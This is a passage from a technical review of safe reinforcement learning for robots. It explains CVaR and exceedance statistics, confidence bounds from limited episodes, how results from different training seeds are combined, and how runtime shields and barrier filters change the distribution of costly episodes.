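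The failures on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are evidence that a better risk measure is not enough. Two of the four kinds of constraint that Tetteh and Fleming describe trained on the tail, and one of those predicted it separately for each action without assuming a bell curve, but both failed along with the others. The researchers also ran their own version of WCSAC on the locomotion tasks. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC. On Hopper its CVaR at 0.1 was 180. Their version kept the multiplier fixed where the original adapts it, so this is not a clean test of WCSAC, and they did not test EVO. Still, a tail-aware signal can only steer training towards a safe and useful policy if training is able to find one. Training found such a policy on the fixed map, but no method in these experiments has found one on the changing layouts.

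### When harms add up

For wear, energy use and cheap breakages, the mean is the right target, and a tail limit can make things worse. Suppose each unit of cost is a scratch on a warehouse floor, and every scratch costs the same to repair. Over 10,000 episodes, the uneven policy, with a mean of 10, makes about 100,000 scratches, give or take 3,000, while a steady policy that makes 12 in every episode makes 120,000. The steady policy has the lower CVaR at 0.1 (12 against 100), so an evaluator who chose by CVaR would get 20% more damage.

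This argument assumes that harm is proportional to cost. If harm grows with the square of the cost, as it might when a burn gets deeper with longer contact, the uneven policy does about seven times as much harm per episode as the steady one (1,000 against 144). In principle, one should then average the harm instead of the step count, and a well-calibrated harm function would remove much of the case for CVaR. But the costs in these experiments are uncalibrated counts of unsafe steps, and 100 such steps in a row are unlikely to do exactly as much damage as 100 scattered over a hundred episodes.

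The average is also a useful guide only when there are many episodes and one owner bears all the harm. A household that runs the uneven robot five times has a 41% chance of at least one bad episode, and uneventful runs in other people's homes don't make up for it. If a bad episode wrecks the robot, the safer episodes that were supposed to offset it never happen.

CVaR also misses some differences between policies, which is a reason to report it alongside the mean rather than instead of it. A policy with 90 episodes at 0 and ten at 25 has the same CVaR at 0.1 as one with 90 episodes at 20 and ten at 25, but the second has about eight times the total cost. CVaR is also an average over the worst episodes, so it can hide a single extreme one. One episode at 1,000 and 99 at 0 give a mean of 10 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 100, as do ten episodes at 100 and 90 at 0. If an episode at 1,000 occurs on average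 once in a hundred runs, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of missing it.

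## What a limited number of episodes can show about the tail

Two 100-episode tests of the same controller would give different numbers. The difference matters most in the tail, because few episodes provide information about it. Estimating an exceedance rate takes the fewest episodes, a quantile somewhat more, and CVaR by far the most.

One invented test can illustrate all three. A robot runs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, each step has a safety cost of at most 1, and the budget is 25 per episode on average. The twelve highest episode costs are 420, 260, 170, 120, 90, 70, 55, 45, 38, 32, 28 and 26. The next five are 22, 18, 15, 12 and 10, another 23 episodes have a cost of 3 each, and the other 60 have none. The mean is 15, well within the budget.

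### How often an episode exceeds the budget

Twelve of the 100 episodes went over budget. If the true exceedance rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the number $K$ of such episodes in a test of $n$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps every value of $p$ that the observed count $k$ does not make implausible. At 95% confidence, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

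$$P(K \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025 .$$

For 12 in 100, the interval runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. It is exact, meaning that it covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the rate and however small the test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) uses only the upper end, under the name binomial tail inversion.

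The Wilson interval is a common alternative. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

The Wilson interval here is 7.0% to 19.8%. It is a little narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval because it is designed for 95% coverage on average, and its coverage can fall slightly short at particular failure rates. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the safer choice for a safety claim. Either is better than the textbook interval $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which shrinks to a single point when there are no failures. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robot manipulation with 42 trials per system, uses Wilson intervals because the textbook formula is unreliable for small counts.

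Clean tests have a simple formula of their own. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. A hundred clean episodes therefore leave a failure rate of up to about 3% possible. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, one needs about 30,000 clean episodes, and a single failure among them means running more. (Some simulation methods need fewer, because they look for failures deliberately.) The formula is a one-sided limit. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 in 100 ends at 3.6%, since it reserves half of its 5% error for the lower end.

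In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) tested a planner that steers a mobile robot through gaps between moving obstacles. It had no collisions in 60 simulated episodes, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 4.9% on its collision rate. A variant that scored moves by their average risk instead of their tail risk had one collision in 60 episodes, which gives a limit of 7.7%.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculate how many episodes a buyer must run to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence:

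| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

The figures in the table hold only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes and, if one fails, continues to 77. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes at the first stage 9.9% of the time and at the second another 4.6%, so its chance of certification is 14.5% instead of 10%. Every further stage would raise it. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends writing down the number of episodes and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the test begins. It also warns against conditions that drift during testing, such as daylight fading in the laboratory. Someone who wants to stop early needs a sequential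 method, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

The interval also applies only to the conditions tested. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting and counted an episode as failed if the robot did not complete its task or its cost exceeded 100. On a point-robot navigation task without sensor noise, a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.87% of episodes, with an upper limit of 3.28%, and so met their 5% requirement. With moderate random noise on its sensors, the same policy failed in 38.9% of episodes. They tested each policy in nine noise settings and divided the permitted error by nine, so that all nine limits hold together with the stated confidence.

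### The cost that marks the worst tenth

The costs sorted in increasing order, $C_{(1)} \le C_{(2)} \le \dots \le C_{(n)}$, are called order statistics. The estimate of the 0.9 quantile is $C_{(90)} = 28$, the 11th highest cost.

An interval for the quantile follows from the binomial distribution again. Suppose for the moment that costs vary continuously, and let $q$ be the true 0.9 quantile. Each episode then has a 10% chance of costing more than $q$, so the number of episodes above $q$ in a test of 100 is binomial with a mean of 10. It is below 5 with a probability of 2.4% and above 16 with a probability of 2.1%. In the remaining 95.5% of tests, between 5 and 16 episodes lie above $q$, which places $q$ between the 17th highest and the 5th highest cost:

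$$P\left(C_{(84)} \le q \le C_{(96)}\right) \ge 0.95 .$$

In the example, the interval runs from 10 to 90. It includes the budget of 25, so the test does not establish whether more or less than a tenth of episodes go over budget. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and ties, which are common in episodic costs, can only raise its coverage.

For more extreme quantiles, 100 episodes give no 95% upper limit. Even the highest of the 100 costs falls below the true 0.99 quantile in $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of tests. A 95% upper limit on that quantile takes 299 episodes, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. In general, putting a 95% upper limit on the cost of a one-in-$m$ episode takes about $3m$ episodes, which is another form of the zero-failure rule.

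### The average of the worst tenth

When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the usual estimate of CVaR is the mean of the $\alpha n$ highest costs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=n-\alpha n+1}^{n} C_{(i)} .$$

CVaR at 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. If that tenth is not a whole number of episodes, the last one counts in part. With 25 episodes, the worst tenth consists of the two with the highest costs and half of the third. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies on fewer than 50 runs. With so few runs, CVaR at 0.1 would depend on at most five episodes.

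The ten highest costs in the example add up to 1,300, so the estimate is 130, more than five times the budget. The worst episode contributes 42 of the 130. If the robot had stayed stuck in that episode until it reached the maximum cost of 1,000, the estimate would have been 188. Small differences between estimates therefore mean little. The Walker2d policy from Tetteh and Fleming that just missed the budget, at 28.3, exceeded it by a total of only 33 over its ten tail episodes.

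The estimate also tends to be too low. Take the earlier policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, whose true CVaR at 0.1 is 100. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimate is the average cost of the worst ten. If six episodes are bad, the estimate is 60. If fourteen are bad, it is still only 100. Over many tests, the estimate averages about 88, because having fewer than ten bad episodes lowers it but having more than ten cannot raise it above 100.

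#### An upper limit without assumptions about shape

A guaranteed upper limit on CVaR requires a maximum possible cost $b$, here 1,000. Without that maximum, an event too rare to appear in the test could raise CVaR to any value. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) handles heavy-tailed costs by assuming a limit on one of their moments, such as the variance, and truncating extreme values in the estimate. For summed costs with a time limit, $b$ is easy to state. For the depth of a violation, such as a contact force, $b$ has to come from the hardware, for instance the greatest force the arm can exert.

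The best-known tool is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of test episodes that cost at most $x$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(x) \ge F_n(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The true distribution can therefore be worse than the sample only to a limited degree. The worst case is to take a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes from the cheap end and give each of them the maximum cost $b$. The CVaR of this pessimistic distribution is an upper limit on the true one. Thomas and Learned-Miller published this bound in 2019 in a form that one can compute directly from the sorted costs. With $C_{(n+1)} = b$,

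$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(C_{(i+1)} - C_{(i)}\right)\max\left(0,\; \frac{i}{n} - \varepsilon - (1-\alpha)\right).$$

At 95% confidence and $n = 100$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.122. That is more than a tenth, so the pessimistic distribution fills the entire worst tenth with episodes at the maximum, and the limit is 1,000. In other words, the calculation yields nothing that was not known before the test. Vincent and colleagues replace the DKW formula with the exact distribution of the largest gap between $F$ and $F_n$, which is always tighter, but at this sample size it lowers $\varepsilon$ only to about 0.121. If larger tests kept the same proportions of costs, the limit would come down slowly:

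| Episodes | $\varepsilon$ | Estimated CVaR at 0.1 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 130 | 501 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 130 | 248 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 130 | 167 |

The original paper claimed that this upper limit does not depend on the maximum cost. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this to the minimum cost. The correction is crucial for safety costs because the term $\varepsilon b/\alpha$ makes up most of the limit in all but the last two rows. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) describes the limit as very sharp in practice but suboptimal in its dependence on $\alpha$, and Thomas mentions an older one that grows only with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ rather than $1/\alpha$. Later work has mostly generalised the 2019 result. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary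 Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives limits for one distribution from samples of a similar one, with the 2019 result as a special case.

A large range of possible costs also makes the mean harder to bound. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to that range. For the navigation policy above, the observed mean cost over 10,000 episodes is 29.3, and the upper confidence bound on the true mean is 44.3.

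#### Narrower limits in the tail

The DKW inequality allows the same error $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the distribution, although the share of very costly episodes can be estimated much more precisely than the share near the middle. Suppose every episode in a test cost nothing. Concluding from DKW that CVaR at 0.1 is at most 25 would take about 240,000 such episodes. The zero-failure rule requires only about 1,200, which is enough to limit the share of episodes with any cost to 0.25%. Even if all of those cost 1,000, they would add only 25 to the average of the worst tenth.

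*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) builds on this difference. It replaces the DKW band with one based on the Berk-Jones statistic, which adapts to the binomial error at each point. It also truncates the statistic so that all its precision goes to the part of the distribution that CVaR uses.

A crude version is possible by hand. Before the test, choose two thresholds, say 100 and 500. An episode's excess over 100 is at most 400 if it costs between 100 and 500, and at most 900 if it costs more. For any threshold $t$, CVaR is no larger than $t + \mathbb{E}[\max(C-t,0)]/\alpha$, so

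$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le 100 + \frac{400\,P(C>100) + 500\,P(C>500)}{0.1} .$$

Four episodes in the example had a cost above 100, and none had a cost above 500. The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds on the true rates are 9.9% and 3.6%, and each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. Together they give a limit of 678 with 95% confidence, which is a third below the DKW result but still 27 times the budget.

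The same reasoning gives a lower bound. Each episode over 25 adds at least 25 to the total cost of the tail, and each one over 100 adds at least 75 more. The lower Clopper-Pearson limits are 6.4% for the 12 episodes over 25 and 1.1% for the 4 over 100, so CVaR at 0.1 is at least $(25 \times 0.064 + 75 \times 0.011)/0.1$, or about 24. This is just under the controller's budget of 25, so this simple method can't rule out that the controller meets its budget, even though the test's estimate is 130. A sharper method might rule it out, but no such method could measure CVaR precisely from these 100 episodes.

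#### Why the bootstrap is too optimistic

Many researchers would use the bootstrap instead. A program draws 100 episodes at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and computes the CVaR of the new sample. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the example, using a large-sample approximation, the standard error is about 48 and the interval is roughly 35 to 225.

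That range depends on the sample's tail closely matching the true tail, though it looks far more useful than 24 to 678. No resample can contain an episode with a cost above 420, because none occurred in the test. The upper end depends on how often the few worst episodes happen to repeat, and rarer or worse episodes don't affect it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one episode in 200 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have zero cost, so the true CVaR at 0.1 is 50. A test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no bad episode. When that happens, every bootstrap resample is all zeros and the interval runs from 0 to 0. An interval with nominal 95% coverage therefore misses the true value in at least 61% of tests. For a test with no bad episodes, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 295, which is far above the true value but does bound it.

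The bootstrap improves as the number of tail episodes grows, provided that no single episode dominates them. With 10,000 episodes and a bounded cost, the worst tenth contains 1,000 episodes, and the method is usually reasonable. With only ten tail episodes, the upper end of the bootstrap interval is not evidence that the tail is short. Vincent and colleagues found a related problem with uncorrected estimates when they compared samples of 40 simulated runs with reference distributions from 1,000. The sample distribution was too optimistic about half the time, as expected without a safety margin, while their 95% limits held in 90% to 97% of 100 repetitions, depending on the task.

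### Episodes and training seeds

Everything so far concerns one finished policy. Training the same method again with a different random seed gives a different policy, and its tail may be much better or worse. Extra episodes reduce the uncertainty about a particular policy but do nothing about this second source of variation. If training seeds differ in mean cost with a standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and episodes of one policy differ with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the average over $m$ seeds with $n$ episodes each has the variance

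$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn} .$$

With $\sigma_s = 20$, $\sigma_e = 60$, and three seeds of 100 episodes each, the standard error is 12.1. Running 10,000 episodes per seed only lowers it to 11.6. Running thirty seeds of ten episodes each keeps the total at 300 episodes and lowers the standard error to 5.0, but ten episodes per policy would be too few to learn anything about an individual policy's tail.

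The evidence needed depends on the claim. A company that will install one policy on its robots needs many episodes of that policy, and the other training seeds are irrelevant. A paper that recommends a training method needs results from many seeds. If the company trains ten policies and keeps the one with the lowest measured CVaR, it should test that policy again on new episodes, because its low score may be partly luck.

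For claims about a method, the sample size is the number of training runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up the training of robot policies, reports success rates over ten independent generation and training trials. The 95% Wilson interval for zero successes in ten extends to 28%, and thousands of additional episodes with the same ten policies would not narrow it. When Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe, they usually base this on three tail-safe seeds. By the zero-failure formula, up to 63% of training runs could still produce an unsafe policy, even if the tail of each tested policy were known perfectly. It would take 59 tail-safe seeds to bring that figure below 5%.

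In their results, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR at 0.1 on HalfCheetah averages 597 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 425. An ordinary t-interval for the average would run from about −700 to 1,890, although the possible values run only from 0 to 1,000. With this much variation, three seeds establish little beyond the fact that training is unreliable.

#### Averaging CVaR or pooling the episodes

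Tetteh and Fleming average CVaR over seeds, while Yang and colleagues pool the episodes of all seeds. These methods can give very different results. Suppose one seed has 100 episodes, each with a cost of 0, and another has 80 episodes with a cost of 0 and 20 with a cost of 100. Their CVaRs at 0.1 are 0 and 100, which average to 50. The worst 20 of the 200 pooled episodes all have a cost of 100, so the pooled CVaR is 100.

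Averaging takes the worst tenth of every seed, including seeds whose worst tenth is harmless. Pooling takes the worst tenth wherever it occurs. If $F$ and $G$ are the cost distributions of two seeds with equally many episodes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\!\left(\tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 G\right) \ge \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) .$$

Mathematicians describe this by saying that CVaR is concave in the distribution. The reason is visible in the formula

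$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\max(C-t,0)] \right\}.$$

For a fixed $t$, the expression in braces for the pooled episodes is the average of the expressions for the two seeds. The pooled calculation uses one $t$ for both seeds, while separate calculations use the best $t$ for each, so the average of their results is never higher than the pooled result. The CVaR estimate is biased low for the same reason, with repeated test samples in place of seeds.

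Means and success rates do not have this problem. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, every task in a benchmark has the same number of runs, so the pooled success rate equals the average of the per-task rates. Researchers used to success rates may therefore not expect averaging to matter for CVaR.

A result from Tetteh and Fleming probably contains a large gap of this kind. For SAC-Lagrangian on Hopper, they report a mean cost of 70 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 97, and the CVaR has a standard deviation of 137 over three seeds. Three nonnegative numbers that average 97 can have a standard deviation that large only if one is near 291 and the other two are near zero. One policy must therefore have caused nearly all of the cost, at an average of about 210 per episode. If the 300 episodes were pooled, the worst 30 would come from that policy and would average between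 210 and 291, at least twice the reported CVaR.

Both numbers are correct. The average of 97 is the expected CVaR of one randomly chosen training run, and the pooled value describes the worst tenth of all episodes when many users each train their own policy. But reporting the three values separately would be more informative here, because two policies were almost perfectly safe and one was over budget in a typical episode.

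An interval around a pooled value also needs care, because the episodes may not be independent. Tetteh and Fleming reset test episode $i$ with the number $1000+i$ for every policy, which is useful for comparing policies. But if the number fixes the layout, 300 pooled episodes contain only 100 different layouts. Episodes from the same policy also share its weaknesses. A binomial interval that treats the episodes as 300 independent trials will usually be too narrow for a claim about the training method. Repeated trials of the same task raise the same problem. VoLo's 42 trials cover 14 tasks, with three trials each, so they are closer to 14 observations than to 42 for estimating how the robot would do on a new task.

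### What to report

The most useful data to publish are each episode's score, length, reason for ending, training seed and reset seed. Anyone can then recompute CVaR at another level, pool or separate the seeds, or apply a different budget. The file for 100 episodes is tiny. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites earlier criticism that papers in the field often leave out even trial counts, starting conditions and failure modes.

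An exceedance curve, which plots the share of episodes above each threshold, conveys most of this on paper. For the example test, with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for each threshold separately, some of its points are:

| Cost above | Episodes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 of 100 | 6.4–20.0% |
| 50 | 7 of 100 | 2.9–13.9% |
| 100 | 4 of 100 | 1.1–9.9% |
| 250 | 2 of 100 | 0.2–7.0% |
| 500 | 0 of 100 | 0–3.6% |

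These intervals are valid for thresholds chosen before the test. Choosing a threshold afterwards requires a band that covers the whole curve at once. For 100 episodes, the two-sided DKW band extends 13.6 percentage points above and below the estimated curve.

The curve also shows how much a verdict depends on the budget, which a result at a single budget could not. GS and colleagues recalculated their limits for the TRPO-Lagrangian navigation policy at several budgets, under small disturbances to its sensors and motors. With a budget of 100, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 3.3% over the nine settings, which meets the 5% requirement. It rose to 19.9% at 50 and 47.5% at 25, the budget that Tetteh and Fleming use.

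Physical AI also repeats a recommendation to summarise results with robust averages such as the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This keeps a few odd runs from distorting a performance comparison, but with safety costs it removes the high-cost runs that make up the tail. In the example, where the mean is 15 and the CVaR is 130, the interquartile mean would be below 1.

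Any reported CVaR should come with the number of episodes in the tail, the number of training seeds and how they were combined, and a confidence interval with the method used to compute it. For the example, it would be enough to write, "CVaR at 0.1 is 130, from the worst 10 of 100 episodes of one policy; the distribution-free 95% upper limit is 678, assuming a maximum cost of 1,000."

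## How a shield changes the distribution of episodes

If a policy's CVaR at 0.1 is 130 against a budget of 25, an engineer can retrain the policy or leave it unchanged and add a shield. The shield checks each proposed action against a model of the machine and its surroundings, and a step at which it changes the action is called an intervention. Shields differ in what they check, so they prevent different bad episodes.

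### Blocking actions that lead to a dead end

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build shields from logic. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a coarse model that lists everything the environment might do next, without probabilities. A program then treats control as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits. Before the machine runs, the program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can follow the rule forever. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this region, either by giving the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing an unsafe choice.

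One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off up to 1 litre per second, and the valve cannot be switched again for three seconds after each switch. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

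If the model is right and the episode starts inside the winning region, the shield prevents every violation of the rule, even in the worst episodes. But if the valve can deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model assumes, opening it at 93 litres can then add 9 litres and overflow the tank. The construction also counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work where the model holds. Taken literally, the shield stops blocking anything once it has observed something the model rules out, so a deployed version would need a cautious default for that case.

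### Keeping a way to stop

A shield does not need a table of all states if the machine has a backup controller that can keep it safe with a simple manoeuvre. The shield checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after one more step of the proposed action. If so, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point $e$. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, accelerates at rate $A$, brakes at rate $B$ and makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

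$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e .$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it accelerates for the full period, and the last gives its braking distance from the new speed. At 20 m/s, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$ m/s² and a decision every second, the train needs 230 m of clear track before it may accelerate.

Under these assumptions, one can prove that the train always stops in time. But if wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², a train that accelerated with 230 m left passes the stopping point at about 9 m/s and comes to rest some 50 m beyond it. The shield brakes the whole way but starts too late. Feng and colleagues address this with a shield that measures how the train actually responds to commands and assumes the weakest braking compatible with the data so far. With a lower bound of 0.8 m/s², it would have required 283 m before letting the train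 accelerate. Until it has enough measurements, this shield makes the train drive more cautiously than necessary.

### Making the smallest correction

For a robot arm, a shield can adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it. A control barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the gap between the gripper and a glass. The filter requires that $h$ never shrink by more than a fraction $\gamma$ in one step, with $0 < \gamma \le 1$. If $h$ starts above zero and the condition holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's action $a_t^{\text{pol}}$:

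$$\min_{a}\; \lVert a - a_t^{\text{pol}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(s_t, a)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

where $f$ is the model that predicts the next state. Replacing the constraint with a linear approximation turns this into a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. *VLSA* (2025) applies the continuous-time version of the condition to VLA actions.

Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a glass, which we can treat as a flat surface, and $\gamma = 0.2$. The policy proposes to move 4 cm towards the glass and 3 cm sideways. The gap may shrink by at most 2 cm, so the filter solves

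$$\min_{u_x, u_y}\; (u_x - 4)^2 + (u_y - 3)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_x \le 2 .$$

The resulting step is 2 cm forward and 3 cm sideways. The gap is now 8 cm, and the next step may use up 1.6 cm of it. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the gap shrinks from 10 cm to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and approaches zero without reaching it.

A barrier filter therefore turns collisions into close approaches. Violations disappear, but time spent in a warning band may increase, and the smallest gaps of many episodes cluster just above zero, leaving little room for error. If the glass is 1 cm closer than the filter's estimate, the gripper touches it on the eleventh step, moving at about 0.2 cm per step, and keeps pressing as long as the policy pushes forward. That episode is mild when scored by the depth of its worst violation, but may be among the worst when scored by the number of unsafe steps.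 If the camera misses the glass, the constraint does not include it, and the gripper hits it at the full 4 cm per step, almost twenty times as fast.

Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. Suppose an object approaches the gripper at 3 cm per step and the gripper can retreat at no more than 2 cm per step. The gap then shrinks by at least 1 cm per step, so once it is below 5 cm, every action shrinks it by more than 20%. An emergency stop is a good fallback among stationary obstacles, but here it makes the impact harder, because the object closes in at 3 cm per step instead of the 1 cm per step possible if the gripper retreats.

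### A filter that reads the robot's target from its own network

A filter for a VLA must let the gripper touch the object it is supposed to grasp while avoiding everything else. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify the obstacles, which takes too long to repeat at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) gets the target from the VLA itself. It uses an attention head, a part of the network that gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. In the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, one head reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to handle. The method adds up that head's recent attention to each object and divides by the object's visible area. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the method exempts it from the constraints. Otherwise it treats every object as an obstacle.

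The filter encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and uses a barrier based on the gap between them. Park and colleagues tested it in simulation on four groups of tasks, each with two arrangements of stationary obstacles and one of moving obstacles. Without the filter, the robot hit an obstacle in 48.5% to 95% of episodes, depending on the setting. With the filter, it hit one in 6.5% to 45.5%.

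The comparison filter received the obstacle's exact position at the start of the episode and never updated it. When obstacles moved, an average of 71% of episodes had collisions with this filter, compared with 76% with no filter and 27% with the filter that updated the position. In one group of tasks, the comparison filter was no better than no filter (90.5% against 90%). The optimisation may have worked perfectly in those episodes, but it was keeping the gripper away from the obstacle's starting position after the obstacle had moved.

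The remaining collisions have several possible causes. The barrier covers only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something. Depth measurements are noisy, the tracker can confuse objects, and the low-level controller does not follow commands exactly. Park and colleagues also relax the condition for separating two ellipsoids, so they call their barrier a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. Delay is another likely cause, because the filter takes an average of 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, and a slower step would act on old positions. Their constraint also accounts for the gripper's next movement but not the obstacle's. They record only whether an episode contained a collision, so we don't know whether the remaining contacts were light or hard.

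*ShieldVLA* is a training method, not a runtime shield. Its safety critic guides training but is not used in deployment, so nothing checks the robot's actions or replaces unsafe ones. The training can make violations rarer, but it cannot rule them out as a shield with a correct model does. The critic learns from a vision-language model's ratings of camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A fixed list of questions often misses failures that the robot rarely encounters, so the method also searches for more questions.

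### The bad episodes that remain

A shield also does not account for harms outside its specification, and it may increase them. The train shield guarantees a stop before the end point, but hard braking could throw a standing passenger to the floor. If the episodic cost includes falls, some episodes may be worse with the shield than without it.

Even when the shield makes no episode worse, the failures that survive can be more severe on average. Suppose that out of 100 episodes 90 cost nothing, nine cost 50 and one costs 550. A shield prevents the nine but misses the last one:

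| Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 5.5 |
| Episodes over a budget of 25 | 10% | 1% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 100 | 55 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 550 | 550 |
| Average cost of a bad episode | 100 | 550 |

One reason to expect this pattern is that an error that prevents the shield from foreseeing a violation may also prevent it from ending one. The shield can miss the same object at every step, and a train's brakes stay weak on a wet track until it stops. But the pattern does not always hold, since the contact with the misplaced glass was gentle. The exceedance rate shows only a tenfold improvement, so evaluators have to examine the severity of the remaining failures to find out whether the pattern holds.

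### Risk per step and risk per episode

On a slippery floor, almost any action might lead to a fall, and a shield that tolerates no risk may block nearly everything. A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

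where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$, either eventually or within a set number of steps. A program computes these risks in advance from a model with known probabilities. During operation, the shield passes an action whose risk is within the threshold and replaces any other, for instance with braking or the least risky action available. If every action is above the threshold, the shield falls back on the least risky ones.

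The formula assumes that the controller behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the policy is free to take another small risk at the next step. Imagine a robot on a ledge. Staying there for one more step carries a 0.001 chance of falling, and the robot could walk away safely at any time. A shield with a threshold of 0.001 allows it to stay, and goes on allowing it at every later step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, if the risks are independent, the chance of a fall is

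$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63 .$$

To keep the chance below 5% for the whole episode, the limit per step would have to be about 0.00005.

The figure of 63% is the worst case if the risk is at most 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before. If 0.001 is only the measured share of unsafe steps, it says much less about episodes. With 1,000 steps per episode, the average is one unsafe step per episode in all of these cases:

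| How unsafe steps occur | Episodes with a violation | CVaR at 0.1, in unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| One episode in 1,000 is unsafe throughout | 0.1% | 10 |
| Independently at each step | 63% | 3 |
| Exactly one in every episode | 100% | 1 |

Remembering past risk would help, but it makes the computation harder. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield without memory for this reason. A run can still reach a state where no action meets the threshold, and the shield then allows any action whose safety is within a set margin of the best available. The paper focuses mainly on the usual case, where the probabilities are unknown, and estimates a range for each from data. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it.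 The robust shield is safer, but it may prevent the robot from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

### Guarantees for whole runs

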